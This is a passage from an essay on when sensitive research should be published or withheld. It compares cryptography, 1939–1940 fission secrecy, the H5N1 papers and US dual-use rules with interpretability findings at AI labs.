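Later disclosures of some discoveries from this period show how much time secrecy gained. James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, had the idea of public-key cryptography by 1970, six years before Diffie and Hellman published it. His colleague Clifford Cocks worked out what is essentially RSA in 1973, four years before the MIT team. GCHQ revealed this work only in 1997.

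Differential cryptanalysis is a general method for attacking ciphers, in which the attacker makes small changes to a message and studies how they alter the encrypted text. IBM's researchers knew the method by 1974 and designed the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard to resist it. They kept the method secret at the NSA's request. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir discovered it independently and presented it in 1990.

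IBM's Don Coppersmith explained in 1994 that revealing the reasons for the cipher's design would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers and gave the United States an advantage over other countries. The secrecy hurt designers who did not know about the attack. The Japanese cipher FEAL, published in 1987, turned out to be badly vulnerable to it.

Differential cryptanalysis resembles a deep interpretability finding more closely than a software bug does, because it is a general insight that helps people both build stronger systems and attack existing ones. Outsiders didn't find it by trial and error for 16 years. So the share of a gain that others would soon have made anyway isn't always high, though it has looked high in the interpretability cases. But few people worked openly on cryptography in the 1970s. Interpretability has many more researchers, and DeepSeek and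 Meituan published similar n-gram tables in the same month.

### HAWK and the weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for the US post-quantum standards. Digital signatures prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it, and post-quantum standards are designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the method, which Claude Mythos Preview found with limited human guidance. The work took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 of computing, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026). HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after publication.

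Publishing everything at once made sense here. No one depended on HAWK yet, and the public review exists to find such weaknesses before a scheme becomes a standard. Researchers had broken several earlier candidates the same way. Outsiders could also check the result easily, because anyone can run the code against a weaker version of HAWK and see whether it recovers the keys (Cryptography Engineering, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, 2026). The cryptographer Matthew Green thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is just now choosing new ones (quoted in Willison, 2026).

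In the second disclosure, a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had told the US government first and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". The weaknesses are mathematical, do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US agency NIST and, in the companies' judgement, pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

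| | HAWK, July 2026 | Weaknesses announced in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In use? | No | Yes |
| What the public learned | The full attack | That weaknesses exist, and what to do |
| Could outsiders check it? | Yes, by running code | No |
| Repair | The designers withdrew the scheme | Everyone affected switches to post-quantum standards |
| When details appear | At once | No date announced |

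*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of confusion before the joint statement. On Monday, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption, which independent cryptographers considered impractical. On Wednesday, the NSA called for faster upgrades and cited private disclosures from AI companies, while a separate government statement denied any "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply.

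The lack of detail made this worse. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had received a briefing, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common types of public-key cryptography, was affected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collected this and other reactions. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes how speculation grew increasingly dire in the absence of details, including fears that banks were days away from being vulnerable. Outsiders still can't tell whether the findings break any algorithm or only weaken some of the assumptions behind it.

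Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was real but saw no immediate threat. This gave the public some assurance without revealing the method, and is probably the most useful part of the episode for others to copy.

The companies had good reasons to withhold the details, because the details could help attackers and changing cryptography takes years. They have brought forward their own switch to new cryptography to the first half of 2027. But they set no date for publishing, so outsiders don't yet know how long "not publishing our methods" will last. Google's researchers found that vendors respond slowly when nobody sets a deadline, and in this case thousands of organisations have to act.

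Telling the US government first raises another difficulty. The NSA can warn the operators of sensitive networks, but it also breaks codes, so it could use an unpublished weakness against systems that haven't switched yet. Nothing in the public statements suggests it is doing so, but the usual reporting procedure assumes that whoever gets the early warning wants the flaw fixed.

The companies, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, also argued that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If that is right, withholding the methods can only gain time, and the value of that time depends on how much of the switch happens before someone else discovers similar methods.

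### What carries over to interpretability

Coordinated disclosure works because someone can fix the flaw, and attackers can do much less with the details once it is patched. An interpretability finding that makes models cheaper to train can't be patched, so it will be just as useful to capability researchers after a 90-day delay. The delay makes publishing it less harmful only if others find it in the meantime.

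If the worry is that capabilities will advance faster than safety methods, better safety methods might count as a kind of patch. But no one can promise them by a certain date, and safety researchers may need the finding to develop them.

Researchers who find something that could speed up AI capabilities also have no obvious party to tell first. A software company that learns of a flaw in its product has a reason to fix it, because its customers could suffer, whereas an AI company that learns of a cheaper way to train models has a reason to use it. If Alibaba's Qwen team had privately told OpenAI and Google about the attention gate before publishing, it would have given its competitors the benefit early without preventing anything. Only a recipient that doesn't train frontier models, such as an independent safety institute, would avoid this conflict of interest, and it might not be able to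 do much with the finding.

Some interpretability findings fit the security procedure. If a researcher discovers that a company's misuse probe fails on a certain kind of prompt, the company can retrain the probe before the researcher publishes. The same goes for a way of weakening the safeguards of a model that runs only on the company's servers. The procedure works less well for open-weight models, because the developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

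A deadline could still be useful for findings that might speed up capabilities if it applied to the lab withholding them. The lab could keep a finding private for six months, then publish it unless someone made a new case for waiting. That would help prevent a temporary precaution from becoming a permanent trade secret. Labs would still have to work out how long the delay should be, and a lab under commercial pressure could make a new case at every deadline.

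Announcing that a finding exists, as Project Zero does with software flaws, is riskier in AI than in computer security. All complicated software has flaws, so an attacker learns little from hearing that macOS has another. But if a lab announced that it had halved its training costs by studying attention heads, every competitor would know where to look. Even a vague announcement can cause trouble, as it did in the December episode.

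Anthropic's flaw ledger offers a safer method. For each unpublished finding, the ledger lists a hash, a short string of characters computed from the finding's text. Nobody can recover the text from the hash, provided the text is hard to guess. Once the company publishes the text, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company already had the text when it listed the hash.

An AI lab could do the same with interpretability findings it withholds, publishing a dated hash of each one. When another group later published the same idea, the lab could reveal its own version. The gap between the two dates would give a rough estimate of how much sooner others would have had the finding if the lab had published it. The lab would have to commit to revealing every hashed finding eventually, because the record would be of little use if it revealed only those that made it look good.

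Before then, disputes might be settled by a committee like the one in the voluntary review of the 1980s. Authors could appeal to that committee, on which the NSA held a minority, and the authors kept the final say. There is no public evidence that researchers at frontier labs have a comparable appeal when their employer blocks a paper. But the NSA's review lasted only a few years, even though it involved just one agency and a small academic field. A review of interpretability findings would need competing companies in several countries to submit their research to people they trust not to pass it on, and a company that didn't take part could publish whatever it liked.

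## Comparison with nuclear physics and the life sciences

Nuclear physicists tried to control what they published long before the NSA asked cryptographers to. In 1939 they nearly agreed to voluntarily withhold research on uranium, but one laboratory declined. They tried again a year later and succeeded. In 2011 biologists faced a similar choice about whether to publish two papers on bird flu. The US government has since moved its main controls in biology from the publication of results to the funding of experiments.

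### Szilard's proposal and Joliot's refusal

At the end of 1938, researchers in Germany discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that the next measurement, of how many new neutrons each split released, could be dangerous. If there were two or more, they could split more nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might power a bomb.

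In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Weart used letters and interviews to reconstruct what followed. Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933, and in 1935 he had suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share results about them only with each other. When he raised the idea again in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it.

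On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a strong group in Paris. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled proposing that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately, and publish nothing if fission turned out to release neutrons. But according to Weart, Szilard mainly told Joliot that a cable might follow. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own uranium experiments and didn't mention secrecy. The French heard nothing more for weeks, assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, and reported in *Nature* in March that fission does release neutrons.

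The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. On 15 March German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia, and a few days later Fermi agreed, against his own view, to ask the *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers. At the end of the month, Szilard and his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris:

1. Authors send their papers to journals as usual, so that the date shows who was first.
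2. The journals delay printing until it is clear that no harm will follow.
3. Meanwhile, the authors send manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark.

Leading British physicists promised their support. Niels Bohr also agreed, although he doubted that anyone could keep the secret from military experts. A group in Washington agreed to withhold its papers. Szilard's friends also recruited the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly every important American physics paper, leaving only the French outside the agreement.

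Joliot's team replied that the plan was "very reasonable but comes too late", and a day later that it would publish. Joliot believed in open international science, but the team also had practical reasons. The proposal came from two refugees on the margins of the Columbia group, with no word from Fermi or Bohr, and the French strongly doubted that every laboratory would keep to it. If others published first, the team might lose the credit and the money it needed to develop nuclear power. It also expected private manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway, and thought a bomb was many years away.

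The French also complained about a February report by an American news service that the Washington group had seen neutrons from uranium, which made it seem that the secret was already out. The group had seen only a few delayed neutrons, which could not sustain a chain reaction. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, traces the complaint to a letter in the *Physical Review* instead. Either way, the French suspected that the Americans weren't following their own plan.

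On 22 April the French team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Within weeks, scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments about uranium, and both governments began to support research.

Weart found that only the Columbia group was doing an experiment similar to the French one, although the French and Fermi believed that physicists everywhere were working on the question. The French therefore overestimated how much of the gain others would soon have made anyway, which is a term in the inequality used earlier to weigh publication. Interpretability researchers who publish because "someone else will find it" could make the same mistake, although in most of the cases so far someone else was close to the same finding.

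### The committee of 1940

After the war began in September 1939, scientists in Germany, France and Britain stopped publishing on fission. Publication continued in the United States, which was still neutral. Szilard withheld a paper of his own on how to build a nuclear reactor and persuaded a graduate student to hold back a doctoral thesis. He also suggested that the government pay young physicists who withheld papers, because they had not yet established their reputations. Nothing came of the suggestion. The DeepMind researcher described much the same problem 85 years later when calling the company's restrictions "a career killer".

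In late May 1940, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that uranium in a reactor would turn into a new element, now called plutonium, that could also undergo fission. Turner didn't realise that he had described the easiest route to a bomb, but he agreed to delay publication. A few weeks later the *Physical Review* printed a letter from the Berkeley physicists Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, reporting the first step of the process Turner had predicted. They hadn't seen the connection to fission. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested against its publication.

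By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was setting up a review through the National Research Council, a body that represents American scientists. He asked journal editors to send him any paper on fission before printing it. His committee mailed the papers to experts, approved harmless ones for publication, and circulated the others only to a few people working on the subject. Breit promised authors that their papers would eventually appear with the original dates and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission.

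The review took few resources to run and had no legal force. Weart stresses that physicists set it up without the government, but they soon had official support. In June 1940 the new National Defense Research Committee, a government body, also blocked further articles on uranium, according to the Nuclear Museum. The plan probably worked in 1940, and not in 1939, mainly because France was falling to the German army. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed it six months earlier.

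The editors of the *Physical Review* later had to decide when to release the papers they had withheld. APS News (2024) describes letters from the 1940s in which three leading physicists debated the question. Turner's paper appeared in 1946. That year, the Atomic Energy Act made information about nuclear weapons secret by law from the moment anyone produced it, with severe penalties for disclosure.

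### What the withheld graphite value may have cost Germany

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. The value was extremely low, so graphite, a cheap form of carbon, could serve as the moderator. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement, and Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, took Szilard's side, and Fermi kept the result private.

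German physicists made their own measurement later that year and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, which was so scarce that they never had enough. Weart writes that publishing Fermi's value "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war.

Historians of the German project give several reasons to doubt that so much depended on one number. Mark Walker found that another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had traced the problem to impurities in the graphite and told the army's research office. The office considered purer graphite too expensive and stayed with heavy water. In 1942 the army decided that nuclear weapons would come too late for the war and gave up control of the project. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* notes that the German state was in no hurry to use German discoveries in nuclear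 physics, and that Germany had no cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, while the United States had several.

A working reactor would also have been only a first step toward a bomb. The Americans ran their first graphite reactor in December 1942 and needed another two and a half years and a vast industrial effort to build a bomb. Germany was unlikely to manage that under bombardment. Keeping the value secret probably slowed German reactor research but didn't decide whether Germany got a bomb.

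The secrecy also affected allies. Two members of Joliot's team, who preferred heavy water, escaped to England in 1940, and British scientists followed them in treating carbon as an unlikely choice. They could have corrected this mistake if they had known Fermi's result. Safety researchers outside an AI lab are in the same position when the lab withholds a useful finding.

### Flerov and the missing articles

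In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's biographical note *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and had classified their research. He wrote to Stalin and urged him to start a Soviet project.

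Flerov had a personal reason to notice, because in 1940 he and a colleague had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron, and no American had responded to their paper. The bookseller and blogger Ptak reports that the Soviet physicist Igor Golovin named this lack of response as one of the things that convinced the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb.

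The Soviet leadership had better information than the letter. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb geographies* that Soviet spies reported large British and American efforts shortly after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. American scientists had not hidden their silence well, either. During the war, TIME reported that the National Academy of Sciences had announced "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* had become so thin that it came out once a month instead of twice.

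Still, Flerov's reasoning was sound, because silence is informative when people know how much a group normally publishes. If an AI lab that regularly wrote about attention heads suddenly stopped, its competitors could guess that it had found something useful there. A lab can reduce this risk by continuing to publish routine work on the same topic. Competitors also learn less from silence when it has several plausible explanations, and commercial secrecy has given frontier labs many of these.

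### The H5N1 papers, 2011 to 2012

By 2011, the bird flu virus H5N1 had killed more than half of the few hundred people known to have caught it, mostly from contact with infected birds. It did not spread between people. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had produced a form that could spread between ferrets, which researchers often use to study human flu. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin had done similar work. The US government had paid for both projects, as *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* recounts. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

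US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both papers. The board advises the government on legitimate research that people could misuse. In December 2011 it unanimously recommended that the journals publish the papers without the details needed to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, its main reason was that the benefits for science and public health did not justify the risk that someone would use the papers to do harm. The board had no legal power over the journals, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out.

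*Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* explains that the board still wanted people with a legitimate need to get the details. But nobody had a system for deciding who qualified, or for stopping recipients from passing the details on. In January 2012 about 40 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, which lasted a year. In February participants at a World Health Organization meeting saw no quick way to set up restricted access and favoured publishing both papers in full.

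Fouchier and Kawaoka then revised their papers and gave the board more data. The board changed its advice at its meeting on 29 and 30 March 2012. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision. The board said the new information had "changed the board's risk-benefit calculation", according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka said he thought the board now better understood how the work could help public health.

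The government accepted the advice. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The only legal obstacle was the Dutch government's demand that Fouchier get an export licence before sending the revised paper abroad. He applied under protest, and the Dutch government granted the licence.

By the time the board met, the modified viruses existed and Fouchier's main result had been presented at a conference, so redaction could have protected only the method. The board also went from a unanimous vote to a two-thirds majority the other way in less than four months. It had better information the second time, so the reversal may well have been right, but it shows how much a verdict can depend on how authors present their results.

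### US rules on dual-use research

Dual-use research produces results that people can use for good or harm. The day before the board's reversal, the US government issued its first policy on such research in the life sciences. The policy required funding agencies to regularly review projects on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. The government issued further policies in 2014 and 2017.

In May 2024 the US government combined its policies on dual-use research of concern, meaning work that others could directly misuse, and on research with pathogens made more likely to cause a pandemic. The new policy greatly expanded the list of pathogens and experiments that needed review, and the universities' association COGR warned of substantial new burdens. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long argued for stricter rules, gave the policy an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024), but regretted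 that the public would learn so little about the risky projects.

The 2024 policy did not take effect as planned on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that told officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", its term for research that might make pathogens more dangerous. Reason (2025) reported that the deadline passed that September with no new policy.

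The replacement, which the United States Government (2026) issued on 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research outright. It drops the list of pathogens and defines the research by seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment, combined with the possibility of serious harm to society. The review has four steps:

1. Before applying for money, the lead researcher states in writing whether the project could lead to any of the seven outcomes.
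2. If it could, a panel of at least five experts at the researcher's institution helps to weigh the risks and benefits and write a safety plan.
3. A single review body for the whole government examines the project, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation.
4. The funding agency decides. It can't fund a project that meets the definition of dangerous research.

A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and be barred from new life-science funding for up to five years. The review body may also check up to a quarter of the projects that researchers declared harmless.

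The controls on publishing are much weaker. Authors must describe the precautions they took if a journal asks. The policy only encourages journals to consider stricter review of sensitive papers. A project's safety plan can also require researchers to alert the publisher before they submit a manuscript. Purely computational work, including software that designs new biological agents, is still allowed unless it involves a foreign country or institution on the government's list of concerns.

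As of late 2026, the ban is official policy but the review is not yet fully working. One part of the document gives agencies 120 days to publish detailed guidance and another gives them 180. The shorter deadline passed on 17 November. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the main US funder of medical research, keeps every flagged project on hold until NIH's own guidance is ready. On 24 November, Harvard Medical School was still telling its researchers to watch for that guidance. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the pause covers 40 projects from 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

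Lipsitch is less happy with this policy. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes him as saying it could turn out in practice to be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

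The rules are tied to federal funding, which leaves a gap for research funded in other ways. In 2022, critics asked why Boston University had not sought federal review for a coronavirus experiment. The university answered that the government had not funded it, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*. The 2026 policy narrows the gap by requiring institutions that take federal money to report such work even when someone else pays for it, but it only encourages companies with no federal funding to do so. Similar rules for AI would miss most frontier research, because the companies pay for it themselves.

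### Evidence on how well review works

Nobody seems to have measured whether these reviews prevent harm. The nearest thing to evidence is that they seldom find problems. *Why has Not There Been More Research of Concern?*, a 2014 paper, examines why they had found so few and describes H5N1 as an exceptional case.

Reviewers may flag few proposals because dangerous research is rare, or because they fail to recognise it. These explanations support opposite policies. One test would be to give several panels the same old proposals, including some that later caused concern, and see whether they flag the same ones. Interpretability researchers could try this with little effort using papers from 2021 and 2022. If experienced reviewers who didn't know the later history failed to flag the work on induction heads, review before publication would probably catch very few risky papers.

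### The five fields side by side

| | Computer security | Cryptography | Nuclear physics, 1940 | Life sciences, US policy of 2026 | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The finder, in contact with the vendor | The author, after advice from the NSA (1980s); the companies, after consulting the government (2026) | A committee of physicists, with journal editors | The researcher's institution, a federal review body and the funding agency | The researcher or the employer |
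| At what stage? | After discovery, before publication | Before publication | Before publication | Before funding, with checks during the work | Usually before publication |
| What do they withhold? | Details of the flaw | Methods of attack, and sometimes designs | Papers on fission | Money for the experiment | Anything from a tool's features to a whole paper |
| For how long? | Usually 30 to 90 days | No fixed limit; 16 years for one method of attack | Until after the war for many papers | As long as the ban lasts | Usually no stated limit; reportedly six months for some DeepMind papers |
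| What ends the secrecy? | A patch or a deadline | Rediscovery, or a decision to release | The end of the war, for papers the law did not then cover | Does not apply, since the ban prevents the work | The lab's decision, or publication by someone else |
| How do they enforce it? | Professional norms and the threat of publication | Mostly voluntary cooperation | Voluntary cooperation, later law | Loss of federal funding | The employer's authority over its staff |

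Interpretability is the only field in the table with neither an outside body to review sensitive work nor a usual date for releasing it. The secrecy policies of MIRI and Conjecture applied only to their own staff. Copying another field's arrangement would be difficult, mainly because researchers often can't recognise a harmful finding in advance and so many people could make the same discovery.

### Recognising the hazard in advance

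Szilard knew before anyone did the experiment that a result of more than one neutron per fission would be dangerous. Biologists can't be as exact, but they can name outcomes to avoid, such as a virus that spreads more easily. The test under the 2026 policy is whether experts would expect more than a trivial chance of such an outcome.

Interpretability researchers have no such test. The induction-head papers did not obviously show how to build a cheaper model, although they later informed the design of H3. A rule against publishing findings that cut training costs would have allowed these papers. Extending the rule to findings that might one day help someone design a model would cover most of the field.

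McMillan and Abelson's letter on the first step towards plutonium is a closer parallel to interpretability research than Szilard's work on neutrons. The letter seemed harmless to McMillan and Abelson, but it alarmed colleagues who were thinking about reactors. Breit's committee could deal with such papers because its members knew about results that others had withheld. A similar committee for interpretability would need people who know what engineers at frontier labs are trying to build. Most of those people work for the labs, and anything they read in a review could help their employers.

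### Keeping a secret within a small group

The physicists' 1939 agreement to withhold fission results failed because of a single refusal, even though only two groups in the world were doing the decisive experiment, most American results passed through one editor, and nearly all the physicists knew each other.

An agreement not to publish is much harder to maintain in a larger field. Suppose, for illustration, that each group that could make a discovery has a 95% chance of keeping to the agreement, independently of the others. The chance that all of them keep to it is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, with five groups, and 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, with 50. The real odds are probably worse because the decisions aren't independent. Joliot's team, for example, published partly because it expected others to.

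For most interpretability research, the relevant number is well above 50. Anyone with a graphics processor can study Gemma, Qwen or gpt-oss, and the Chinese labs that publish the most about model design have no evident reason to join an American agreement. The physicists of 1940 also had a common enemy and a war that everyone could see, whereas AI researchers disagree about how dangerous faster progress is and work for competing employers.

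A small group could still keep secret a finding that requires access to the internals of an unreleased frontier model, but its members would be the companies best placed to use the finding. This was not a problem for Breit's committee, which sent its withheld papers to the physicists working on fission because it wanted to keep the results from Germany while American research continued.
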